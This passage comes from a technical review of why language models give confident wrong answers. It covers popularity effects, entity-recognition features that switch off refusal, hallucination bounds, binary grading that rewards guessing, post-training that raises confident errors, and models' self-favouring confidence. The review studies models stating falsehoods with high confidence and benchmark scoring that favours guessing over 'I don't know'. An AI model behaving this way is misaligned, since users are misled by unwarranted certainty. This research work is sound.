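Part of this excess comes from the formula, which averages the probabilities of an answer's tokens. Suppose a model gives "Los" a probability of 0.3 and then "Angeles" 0.99. The average is about 0.65, but the model would answer "Los Angeles" in only about 30% of samples, so high confidence on this measure does not imply that repeated samples would agree.

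To find out which wrong answers received the most confidence, the team computed partial correlations. A partial correlation measures how closely two quantities move together once the effect of others has been removed. Here it relates confidence either to the co-occurrence of the question's entity with the model's answer or to the popularity of that answer, while holding the other one and the popularity of the question's entity constant. Among wrong answers only, the results were:

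| Questions | Models | Confidence and co-occurrence | Confidence and answer's popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Five open models | 0.18 to 0.27 | 0.19 to 0.31 |
| Films | ChatGPT | 0.50 | −0.11 |
| Songs | Five open models | 0.14 to 0.46 | 0.01 to 0.21 |
| Songs | ChatGPT | 0.66 | −0.01 |
| Birthplaces | Two open models | −0.10 and −0.02 | −0.02 and 0.10 |
| Birthplaces | ChatGPT | 0.04 | −0.10 |

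For films and songs, models were more confident in a wrong answer if it appeared more often with the subject. As the Qwen2.5 series grew from 7 to 32 billion parameters, the correlation between confidence in wrong answers and co-occurrence rose slightly, from 0.20 to 0.23 for films and from 0.22 to 0.24 for songs. An answer's own popularity mattered less consistently, and it did not raise ChatGPT's confidence.

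The birthplace questions provide the best evidence that models fall back on popular answers, but neither co-occurrence nor the answer's popularity predicts confidence on them. Ni and colleagues suggest that there was too little variation to detect an effect, because nearly all the cities the models named were popular and nearly all the co-occurrence counts were tiny. This is plausible, but it means that no single set of questions clearly supports both halves of the view. The models were, however, slightly more confident in wrong birthplaces for better-known players, with correlations of about 0.16 between confidence and the player's popularity.

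All of this evidence is correlational, as the team acknowledges, and the confidence measure allows another explanation. Once a model has written "Steven", it can easily predict "Spielberg", but an obscure director's surname is harder to predict from the first name. Familiar names therefore have a higher average token probability, even if the model is no more confident in them as answers.

Higher confidence in answers that often co-occur with the subject is usually justified, because right answers co-occur with it much more often than wrong ones do. For Qwen2.5-32B's answers about films, the median was 16 articles for right answers and zero for wrong ones. This difference is also why Ni and colleagues could use the co-occurrence counts to correct a model's confidence. Errors arise when the strongest association is not the relation that the question asks about.

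### A test in which the popular option is always wrong

The correlations do not show whether popularity causes the errors. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, published in August 2026, tests this by changing only the wrong options in multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o generated 20 wrong answers to each of 12,210 questions, and the researchers chose three for each version of the question. The baseline version uses three chosen at random. The "popular trap" uses three with more Wikipedia page views than the right answer, and the "reverse control" uses three with fewer.

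*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* reports as its main result that the average confidence of 22 open models stayed at about 0.54 to 0.59 whether they chose an option of low, medium or high popularity, while their accuracy fell from 0.45 for low-popularity choices to 0.03 for high-popularity ones. The paper measures confidence as the probability that the model gives to the letter of its chosen option, which is again a token probability.

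However, the design of the questions largely causes this fall in accuracy. The figures come from the popular trap, applied to 874 questions that require combining several facts. The researchers scaled popularity within each question so that the most popular option scores 1, and they counted an option as highly popular if it scores above 0.7. The right option is always the least popular of the four, so it can score that high only if all four are almost equally popular. Random guessing would also be wrong nearly every time it picked a highly popular option.

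The remaining finding is that confidence did not fall for popular options. But popular options were always wrong in this test, unlike in ordinary questions, and the questions gave no sign of this. The result shows that models can be confident in a familiar answer that is wrong, but not that confidence and accuracy would diverge in the same way on questions people actually ask.

Overall accuracy is a fairer test, because a pull towards popular options should lower it in the trap and raise it in the reverse control. For the 22 open models, accuracy rose from 42.5% in the baseline to 43.3% in the reverse control, but it rose slightly more in the trap, to 43.8%. The researchers suggest that very famous wrong options are sometimes easier to rule out because they have little to do with the question. They report that 29% of the errors in the trap were on questions that the same model answered correctly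 in the reverse control. But accuracy was about the same in both, so the models must have answered roughly as many questions correctly in the trap and wrongly in the reverse control.

The results for stronger models are better evidence for the view. On the same 874 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65.1% in the baseline, 58.7% in the trap and 67.3% in the reverse control. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62.8%, 55.4% and 64.6%. Only the wrong options changed, so the drops of six to seven points in the trap do not follow from the design. They suggest that popular alternatives draw these models away from right answers. The researchers had no token probabilities for these models, so they could not compare the models' confidence.

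In another version, the right option was "none of the above", and the wrong options were one very popular name and two obscure ones. The open models chose "none of the above" only 11% of the time and the popular name 34% of the time. If they had spread their remaining choices evenly, each name would have received about 30%, so the popular one had only a small advantage. The larger problem was that the models tended to choose a name, popular or obscure, over "none of the above", which matches what Kadavath and colleagues found with Anthropic's models in 2022.

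### How a frequent association could outweigh the question

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical account of how frequency could lead a model to the wrong answer. In their account, the model first picks out a cue in the question, which they call a key, and then retrieves a relation that goes with it, which they call a task. Several of these cue-relation paths compete, and each starts with a weight that reflects how often its cue and relation occurred together in training.

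In one example, a question describes a physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity, and asks whether this is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. The "not" rules out Einstein, but text about special relativity mentions him so often that a model may follow the association and answer "Einstein" anyway.

Let $\pi$ be the training frequency of a path and $c$ the probability that the path gives to its own answer. The main theorem states that, approximately,

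$$\frac{P(\text{wrong answer})}{P(\text{right answer})} \ge \frac{\pi_{\text{wrong}}}{\pi_{\text{right}}} \times \frac{c_{\text{wrong}}}{c_{\text{right}}}$$

If the wrong path was four times as frequent as the right one and both paths produce their answers with equal probability, the wrong answer is at least four times as probable as the right answer. With only two possible answers, the model would be wrong in at least 80% of samples, and two samples would agree at least 68% of the time.

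The theorem relies on the strong assumption that the rest of the question does not change the relative weights of the two paths. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, because a model unaffected by the word "not" will follow the more frequent association. Hu and colleagues defend the assumption for pairs of candidates that rarely appear together in the training text, where the model has had little chance to learn to distinguish them. They also show that the result still holds when the question shifts the weights by a limited amount, provided the difference in frequency is large enough.

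Ni and colleagues report that, among facts with similar co-occurrence counts, their models were more accurate when the count was high relative to the popularity of the question's entity. This fits the picture of competing associations, since the same number of mentions seems to help less when an entity has many other associations.

To test the account, Hu and colleagues wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both, adds a fact that rules one out, and asks which scientist is meant. Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, whose model family had helped write the questions, to 37% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, the highest error rate was 3.4%, and most models made no errors.

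The team also asked about the decisive fact separately for each scientist. With low reasoning effort, GPT-5.2 chose the wrong scientist in 11.8% of the questions, and in 58% of those cases it had answered both separate questions correctly. Across all models and settings, the share of errors with both answered correctly ranged from 36% to 80%. Many of the errors therefore occurred even though the model could give the relevant facts when asked directly.

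Fame alone does not explain these errors. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of the questions, yet every model and setting had a lower error rate on those questions. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort was wrong on 8.2% of them, compared with 13.5% of the others. One possible reason is that a model knows more about a famous scientist, including the fact that rules them out. Hu and colleagues conclude that the errors come from specific associations, such as one between a person and an award or a university. But they did not measure frequencies in the training data, so the test does not establish that frequent associations caused the errors.

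Repeated sampling did little to reveal the errors. For Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024, semantic entropy distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.53 and SelfCheckGPT with 0.58, both close to the chance level of 0.5. These questions have only two possible answers, so a model that gives the wrong scientist a high probability will usually repeat that answer.

### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

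An assistant's decision to answer at all also seems to depend partly on whether it recognises the name in the question. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied this inside Gemma 2, a family of open models that Google released in 2024. They asked about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

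The team then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into simpler components, to look for components that distinguish the two groups. Some were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones, across all four entity types. The "unknown" component responded to the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and to an invented Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine".

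These components affect what the model does. The smallest Gemma 2 model refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities when the team strengthened its "unknown" component. It even declined to say where LeBron James was born. Removing the component from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. The component also weakened the mechanism that normally moves facts about an entity to the position where the model writes its answer.

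Strengthening the "known" component had a smaller effect, reducing refusals only slightly. In one case, though, it led the model to make up facts about an invented player, Wilson Brown. The model at first declined to say when he was born, but after the change it stated that he was a professional baseball player born on August 1, 1994. The change made the name look familiar but added no knowledge about the person. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

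Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025), Claude declines to speculate by default and answers only when something inhibits this default, which recognising a name can do. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, the model can therefore make up an answer when it recognises an entity but lacks specific knowledge about it, because the recognition switches off the refusal.

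The recognition mechanism can also let a model state a false belief. In *Entity Recognition Feature Steering in Gemma 2 2B*, an informal follow-up to the work of Ferrando and colleagues, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic. Interventions on its recognition components still worked, so recognising the tower evidently did not depend on having the right city stored.

Names affect recall as well as refusal. In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) gave models a description of a person and asked them to pick out another fact about the same person. For little-known entertainers, using a description instead of a name lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 17 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A familiar name therefore helps a model recall stored facts, and treating it as a reason to answer is usually sensible.

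This mechanism suggests that moderately familiar names can be more likely to draw a wrong answer than the rarest ones. A completely unfamiliar name may lead the model to refuse, while a moderately familiar one can switch off the refusal even if the model never stored the fact. The same can happen with famous names when the link to the answer is rare, as in GPT-4's error about the sister college of Trinity College, Oxford. But Ferrando and colleagues tested whether a model answers, not how confident it is when it does. Whether repeated answers would agree depends on which other answers are plausible. An invented birth date could easily change from one sample to the next, while an invented occupation could be "actor" every time.

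## The view that training makes errors on rare facts confident

A lack of knowledge explains why a model gets a rare fact wrong, but not why an assistant gives the wrong answer with confidence. One explanation is that the base model errs because the fact was rare in its training text, and post-training then makes the error confident by rewarding a definite answer over an admission of ignorance. If so, the scatter that Nakkiran and colleagues found in base models' answers should shrink after post-training. The harm should be greatest for rare facts, because more of the answers about them are already wrong.

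### Why base models err on arbitrary facts

A model that has learned to add can work out a sum it has never seen, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) showed that even a well-trained base model must produce falsehoods about facts that have no learnable pattern. The rate depends on the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text.

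The share of statements that appear only once in a training text indicates how much the text leaves out. Suppose a text contains ten birthday statements: four about Albert Einstein, three about Marie Curie, and one about each of three obscure people. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing uses this share, here 3/10, as the probability that the next birthday statement will be about somebody new. A model that imitates the text will therefore give birthdays for people it has never seen about 30% of the time, and almost all of those dates will be wrong.

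Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". Let *N* be the number of training examples, *s* the share of them that are the only example to answer their question, and *E* the number of possible wrong answers to each question. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

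where δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. For birthdays, *E* is 364. If 20% of 100 million training examples are one-offs and the model is perfectly calibrated, it must err on at least 18.0% of questions. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can keep its error rate down to about *s*, in this case 20.1% at most. With only 10,000 examples, the term containing *N* exceeds 0.9 and the bound is empty.

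The unavoidable errors fall on facts that never appeared in training. A model that memorised every birthday it saw and guessed the rest would come close to the bound while correctly recalling every birthday that appeared only once. Real models also forget or fail to retrieve much of what they have seen, so their error rates on rare facts can be considerably higher.

In this theorem, a model is calibrated if the answers to which it gives more than a minimal probability make up the same share of its output as of the training text. This is narrower than the usual meaning, that confidence matches accuracy. A model could avoid every error by replying "I don't know" about anyone it had not seen, but people who write about birthdays rarely write that, so its output would no longer match the training text. Kalai and colleagues show that δ, the difference between the two shares, equals the slope of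 the training loss under a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities, so ordinary training should push δ towards zero.

The theorem's other assumptions are strong. Each right answer must be random, with every option equally likely and no connection to the answers to other questions. The training text must contain no errors, and users must ask about people in the same proportions as the text mentions them. Birthdays come fairly close to meeting these assumptions, but occupations don't, because a name in a film's credits suggests "actor". The 2/*E* term also makes the bound empty for questions with only one or two wrong answers. The theorem therefore does not cover the questions on which a familiar answer is most likely to be mistaken for knowledge. *Innovation* (2026) notes a further limit of the 2023 version, whose error term grows with the size of the training text relative to the number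 of statements the text leaves out. For a large enough text, that bound is empty too, unless one adds an assumption about the probabilities of the missing statements.

The theorem concerns how often a base model errs, not how confident it is. A model that guesses evenly among 365 dates will almost never give the same date if asked twice. Kalai and colleagues saw similar variation in an assistant, DeepSeek-V3, when they asked it three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, while the true date is in autumn. The model should have declined, but a user who compared the answers would have seen that it was guessing.

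### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

Post-training could teach a model to decline such questions, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining.

They propose that each test question should state a confidence threshold *t* and that a wrong answer should cost *t*/(1−*t*) points. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

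$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. As an illustration, suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, one model declines and the other guesses, with a 10% success rate.

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Score of the model that declines | Score of the model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 64 |
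| 50% | 1 | 60 | 28 |
| 75% | 3 | 60 | −44 |
| 90% | 9 | 60 | −260 |

The paper gives the penalty at a 75% threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3. Under ordinary grading, the guesser scores four points higher despite making 36 errors. Stating the threshold in the question lets a model adjust to it. If the penalty is hidden, whether a model does better by guessing more or less often depends on the penalty.

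Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade each reply on a scale, and the grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair reply containing errors.

Right-or-wrong rewards can also raise agreement between samples. In the earlier basketball player example, the model gave Chicago a probability of 0.6. If its prior is accurate, always answering "Chicago" is right 60% of the time, compared with 42% for sampling at temperature 1. A reward for right answers therefore favours moving all the probability to Chicago, whereas the loss used to train base models favours leaving it at 0.6. After that shift, even a user who samples at temperature 1 sees only Chicago, as if the model were running at temperature 0. With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer,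 the best policy would be to decline, because 60% is below the 75% threshold.

When many birth years are equally likely, a model that always gives the same one is right no more often, on average, than a model that varies its answer. Rewarding right answers therefore doesn't favor repeating one year, but it doesn't keep the answers varied either, so whether they stay varied depends on the rest of the training.

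The grading argument explains what the incentives favour, but it doesn't establish how strongly they affect actual models. Kalai and colleagues support it with their review of benchmarks and did not test it by training models under different scoring rules. They also note that post-training reduces some errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Developers evidently have some influence over how often models make up facts, since some models in *Beyond Questions* did so about non-existent entities far more often than others.

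### The same models before and after post-training

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave an early indication that post-training changes confidence. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's token probabilities were well calibrated, but they were much less so after reinforcement learning. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison on facts. They tested base and post-trained versions of five open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 22,267 questions, 12,509 from PopQA and 9,758 from TriviaQA.

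They measured confidence as the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, which is not a black-box signal. They counted an error as confident if this mean was 0.95 or more. The last two columns below, calculated from their counts, give the share of answers meeting that threshold that were wrong.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Increase | Wrong above 0.95, base | Wrong above 0.95, post-trained |
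|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14× | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35× | 3% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 16× | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 10× | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 20× | 4% | 23% |

The 10- to 35-fold increase is the paper's main result, but it partly reflects a general rise in confidence, since the number of right answers above 0.95 also grew, by a factor of 1.7 to 3.6. The last two columns are more useful for deciding whether to trust an answer. Above 0.95, the base models were wrong about as often as their confidence implied, while the post-trained models were wrong two to five times as often as a confidence of 0.95 allows. However, only 5% to 16% of the post-trained models' errors were above the threshold.

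The paper's numbers are inconsistent. The count of confident errors for the post-trained Mistral-7B is 1,366 in the main comparison, 1,630 in two other tables, 1,615 in a fourth and 1,404 in the text of an appendix. For Qwen3-8B it is 1,768 in one place and 924 in another. Post-training lowers Mistral-7B's accuracy from 52% to 42% in the main comparison, but in the results for each question set it raises accuracy from 29% to 38% on PopQA and from 45% to 60% on TriviaQA. Qwen3-8B has the largest increase in confident errors, 35-fold, in the main comparison, but the smallest, 10-fold, in the test of prompt formats, where Llama 3 8B has the 35-fold increase. All the comparisons of base and post-trained versions show a severalfold rise, so the direction is probably right, but the exact multipliers deserve little weight.

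Part of the rise comes from the chat format, the markers that divide a conversation into the user's and the assistant's turns. When Huang and colleagues removed these markers and gave the post-trained models a bare question, Mistral-7B's confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864, compared with 63 for its base version. Llama 3 8B's fell from 637 to 108 (base version 18), and Qwen3-8B's from 924 to 378 (base version 92). They conclude that changes to the model's weights account for most of the overconfidence, but by these counts, removing the format eliminated between about half and 85% of the increase. The comparison is also imperfect because the base models saw two worked examples and the post-trained models saw none.

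### Which part of post-training raises confidence

The best evidence about individual training stages comes from Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose developers published the model after each stage. Its answers stayed about three tokens long throughout, so length did not distort the comparison.

| Stage | Confident errors | Wrong among answers above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 4% |
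| After training on example answers | 258 | 8% |
| After training on preferences | 621 | 12% |
| After training on rewards for verifiably right answers | 852 | 13% |

Every training stage added confident errors, even training on examples, after which Nakkiran and colleagues' theory predicts that a model will still be calibrated. The two results need not conflict, because the theory is about how meanings are distributed across many sampled answers, and this test used the token probability of a single answer.

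Answer length strongly affects that measure. In a similar comparison based on Mistral-7B, confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after training on examples, then rose to 655 after training on preferences. They fell largely because the model had started answering in full sentences, and the many possible wordings lowered the average probability of its tokens.

Huang and colleagues attribute the rise at the preference stage to the training objective. In direct preference optimisation, a common method, the model sees pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, and the loss for each pair is

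$$-\ln \sigma(\beta \Delta)$$

Here σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1, β is a constant, and Δ is how much more the training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one. The loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so no finite gap between the two answers minimizes it. If the base model had learned nothing about the subject, the training can still widen the gap without teaching it anything that would help with similar questions. But the gradient with respect to Δ shrinks as the gap grows. When βΔ reaches 5, the gradient is less than 2% of its initial size, so the team's proof that the gap grows without limit applies to endless training, not a normal run.

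They tested the idea by training the post-trained Mistral-7B further on 3,000 preference pairs. The model made 1,630 confident errors after one pass and 2,409 after eight. With a modified objective that caps the gap, it made 1,591 after one pass and 1,559 after eight. This supports the view that the objective helps cause confident errors, but the cap made almost no difference after one pass, and eight passes are a stress test.

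### Do the models repeat these errors?

High token probability would matter less to an outside user if repeated samples disagreed. Huang and colleagues drew ten new answers for each of 1,000 confident errors. They report that 68.4% of Mistral-7B's errors and 72.3% of Qwen3-8B's recurred at temperature 0.7, falling to 44% and 50% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.7, at most 7% of the new samples contained the right answer, so most samples that did not repeat the original error contained a different one.

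The meaning of the 68.4% is unclear, because the main text presents it as the share of errors that the model repeated, while an appendix treats it as the share of samples that contained the original error. The results also fit poorly with how the team chose the errors. A five-token answer with a mean token probability of 0.95 has a total probability of at least 0.95⁵, or 0.77, so it should recur in more than three-quarters of samples at temperature 1. In the table, the most common answer accounts for only 53% of samples for Mistral-7B. Much longer answers could explain the gap, but the prompt asked for only a name.

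Huang and colleagues also state that semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but 0.51 in post-trained ones. Their tables contain neither result. The closest figures are for sample agreement, with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen3-8B, which the team calculated only on answers with a token probability of at least 0.95. This excludes the answers on which samples are most likely to disagree. In the main comparison, about nine in ten of Mistral-7B's errors fall below that threshold, and agreement might identify many of them.

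For Qwen3-8B, the same rows list a false-alarm rate of zero at a setting that detects 95% of the target cases. That would put the AUROC near 1, which contradicts the listed 0.51. The 0.51 figure therefore doesn't show that sample agreement fails on post-trained models in general.

### Whether rare facts suffer most

The paper's claim about rarity is based on a chart of PopQA results, in which confident errors peak for subjects with 10 to 10,000 monthly page views. Subjects in that range probably supply a large part of PopQA's randomly drawn questions, so a raw count of errors could peak there even if the error rate were the same everywhere. Huang and colleagues describe the chart as showing rates, which would correct for this. But they do not list the number of questions in each band, so readers cannot confirm that the peak remains when errors are divided by questions.

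Their results for each question set allow a rougher check, because PopQA has more obscure subjects than TriviaQA. Among the post-trained models' answers above 0.95, the share that was wrong was:

| Model | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9% | 3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11% | 5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 12% | 5% |

Answers given with the same confidence were two to three times as likely to be wrong on PopQA as on TriviaQA. The base models show a smaller gap in the same direction, with 0.4% to 1.6% wrong on PopQA and 0.3% to 1.0% on TriviaQA. This fits the view that post-training does the most damage on rare facts. But the two sets also differ in how their questions were written, and the counts come from the results that conflict with the main comparison.

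The errors also seem to have different causes. When Mistral-7B was confidently wrong on TriviaQA, the first token of the true answer typically ranked sixth among the model's candidates, compared with 42nd on PopQA. The model apparently had some relevant knowledge for the trivia questions and little about PopQA's obscure subjects, yet it was equally confident in both cases.

Familiar associations probably help determine which wrong answer a model gives confidently. In a review of 500 confident errors, Huang and colleagues classified 44% as closely related to the correct answer, such as Ian Fleming in place of John le Carré, and 32% as better-known or more typical examples, such as Saskatoon in place of Regina as the capital of Saskatchewan. Post-training could therefore strengthen a guess that the base model already favoured. Several of the paper's examples, including the director of *Star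 Wars* and the country where the Battle of Waterloo took place, are not rare facts.

Zhang and colleagues found plenty of scatter in what Qwen3-14B, an assistant model, wrote about obscure people, so post-training does not remove all the scatter on rare facts. This fits the view if post-training makes a minority of errors confident and leaves most of them uncertain, as the counts from Huang and colleagues also suggest.

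### How reasoning affects repeated errors

Many recent assistants write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Comparing them with other models reveals little about the effect of reasoning, since the models usually also differ in training and size. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by using Qwen3, which can answer with reasoning on or off using the same weights. He drew eight answers per problem at temperature 0.6 from versions with 8 and 32 billion parameters.

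His measure is the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem match. If a model gives four wrong answers, of which three are identical, 3 of the 6 possible pairs match and the score is 0.5. The averages were:

| Problems | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
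| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

Wrong answers matched each other more often with reasoning in all ten comparisons. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the remaining errors might have come from harder problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparisons on problems where the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning. He dropped one of the ten comparisons because it had too few such problems, and the other nine still showed an increase, with a median of 0.12.

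For a user, the greater accuracy partly offsets the more consistent errors. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% without reasoning to 14% with it. But token probability became less dependable with reasoning. In the 8B model, a higher probability for the final answer was associated with right answers when reasoning was off and with wrong ones when it was on.

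None of these benchmarks specifically tests rare facts. MATH-500, AIME and AMC contain mathematics problems, GPQA-Diamond contains difficult science questions, and MMLU-Pro contains exam questions from many subjects. Some of the exam questions may depend on obscure knowledge, but Althoubi did not separate them from the rest.

Reasoning might affect answers about rare facts differently depending on whether the model has stored those facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that reasoning helps models produce rare facts they have stored, in which case greater agreement among repeated answers would be justified. If the model has not stored the fact, reasoning cannot retrieve it and may only lead the model to the same plausible guess each time. In *Beyond Questions*, longer reasoning made Claude Opus 4.6 answer about more entities with lower precision. This is consistent with repeated guessing,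 but the experiment did not measure whether repeated answers agreed.

### Stated confidence and the model's own answers

Most of the evidence for this view uses token probability, but a post-trained model might still be able to report its uncertainty in words even if its token probabilities no longer reflect it. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues found evidence of this in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023). In the assistants they tested, all from 2023 or earlier, confidence stated in words or numbers was better calibrated than token probability.

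A newer test is less encouraging. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and post-trained versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They used MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions from 57 subjects. Averaged over the six models, the expected calibration errors were:

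| Signal | Base models | Post-trained models in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the options | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Self-evaluation, measured by token probability | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Confidence stated as a percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Confidence stated in words | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Post-training made every signal worse, and the stated ones were the worst. But the test does not quite refute Tian and colleagues, because it treated the signals differently. A high token probability for one of the four options lowers the others. For the other three signals, the team asked about each option separately. Three of the four options were always wrong, so a model that stated 80% every time would have an error of 0.55. The figures support the narrower conclusion that post-training worsens stated confidence in these models, but they don't establish that token probability is the better guide to whether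 a model's chosen answer is correct.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested whether a model's confidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. They placed each option either in the assistant's turn, as though the model had just said it, or in the user's turn. The post-trained models were more confident in answers presented as their own, by an average of 16 percentage points in self-evaluation, 18 when they stated a percentage and 27 when they chose from a scale running from "very low" to "very high". The difference was smaller when the questions had no listed options. GPT-5.2 was also more confident in answers presented as its own, by 8, 11 and 22 points.

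Confidence in the four options of a question should add up to 100%, since only one is right. Depending on the signal, the average total was 135% to 243% when the answers appeared to come from the user and 198% to 315% when they appeared to be the model's own.

The team explains the bias as trust in the model's own output, with the fact that the model gave an answer treated as a reason to believe it. But the model had not chosen most of these answers, because the team inserted all four options in turn. Placing an answer in the assistant's turn was enough to raise confidence in it. The prompts also differed slightly in wording, with "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, which may account for part of the difference.

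The team did not sort its questions by rarity, so the bias may be no larger for obscure subjects than for famous ones. The results suggest that the bias raises confidence in some answers more than others. A uniform increase would harm calibration but would not change the ranking of right and wrong answers. The gap was most visible among wrong options that the models rated near zero when the user appeared to offer them. When these options were presented as the model's own, some received confidence as high as 60%, which brings them closer to right answers and makes them harder to filter out.

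## How the three signals change from common to rare entities

A signal calibrated on common facts stays calibrated on rare ones only if it falls as much as accuracy does. In the measurements so far, sample agreement falls, but less than accuracy does, and stated confidence barely falls. The evidence on self-evaluation is less direct because it compares right answers with wrong ones instead of common facts with rare ones.

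### Agreement on obscure people's birth years

Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of sample agreement across levels of popularity in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*. They asked Mistral-7B, an open assistant model from 2023, for the birth years of about 5,000 people. They scored each answer with a version of SelfCheckGPT in which a small separate model estimates how strongly further samples contradict the answer. The confidence score is 1 minus the average contradiction, so it is a black-box signal close to sample agreement.

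Over all 5,000 people, the scores matched accuracy well. The match was worse for obscure people than for popular ones, as measured by backlinks, the number of other Wikipedia pages that link to a person's article. Nationality made a larger difference. The match was satisfactory for Americans and French people but very poor for nearly all Indian and Chinese people.

Chen and colleagues show these differences as curves and do not state the size of the gaps. They also do not compare equally popular people across nationalities, so Indian and Chinese people may have fared worse because the training text contains less about them. Another possible cause is that the questions identified people only by name, so the model could have repeatedly given the birth year of a better-known namesake.

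The team also asked who founded various businesses and who composed various songs. With all three kinds of question combined, Mistral-7B's agreement scores were too high even on average. Answers with a score of about 0.5 were right only about 20% of the time. At a given score, answers about popular entities tended to be right more often than answers about obscure ones.

### How a good average hides a bad group

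Suppose a model gives 50% confidence to every answer in two equally large groups of questions, and is right 80% of the time in the first group and 20% in the second. Half of its answers are right overall, so it is perfectly calibrated. Yet its confidence is 30 points too low for the first group and 30 points too high for the second. This error is called grouping loss.

Grouping loss is one of three parts of the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Let *S* be the confidence in an answer, *C* the accuracy of all answers given that confidence, *Q* the true chance of being right on that particular kind of question, and *Y* the outcome. Then

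$$\underbrace{E[(S-Y)^2]}_{\text{Brier score}} = \underbrace{E[(S-C)^2]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{E[(C-Q)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{E[(Q-Y)^2]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}$$

In the example, the Brier score is 0.25. Calibration loss contributes nothing, and grouping loss contributes 0.3², or 0.09. The remaining 0.16 is irreducible, because even someone who knew the group could not tell which of its answers were right.

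To estimate grouping loss, one has to decide what the groups are. Chen and colleagues used a decision tree, which sorted the questions into groups according to the model's internal representation of each question, so that questions with similar over- or underconfidence fell together. The table converts their results for Mistral-7B into typical gaps in percentage points, by taking square roots. (Some of their published scores exceed the normal maximum, evidently because they add the squared errors for both outcomes, and the conversion allows for this.)

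| | Birth years | Founders | Composers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement: gap between confidence and accuracy | 8 | 22 | 14 |
| Agreement: further gap between groups | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Stated confidence: gap between confidence and accuracy | 83 | 85 | 69 |
| Stated confidence: further gap between groups | 4 | 6 | 22 |

Stated confidence was a far worse signal than agreement on every kind of question. On birth years, Mistral-7B must have been wrong most of the time while stating very high confidence.

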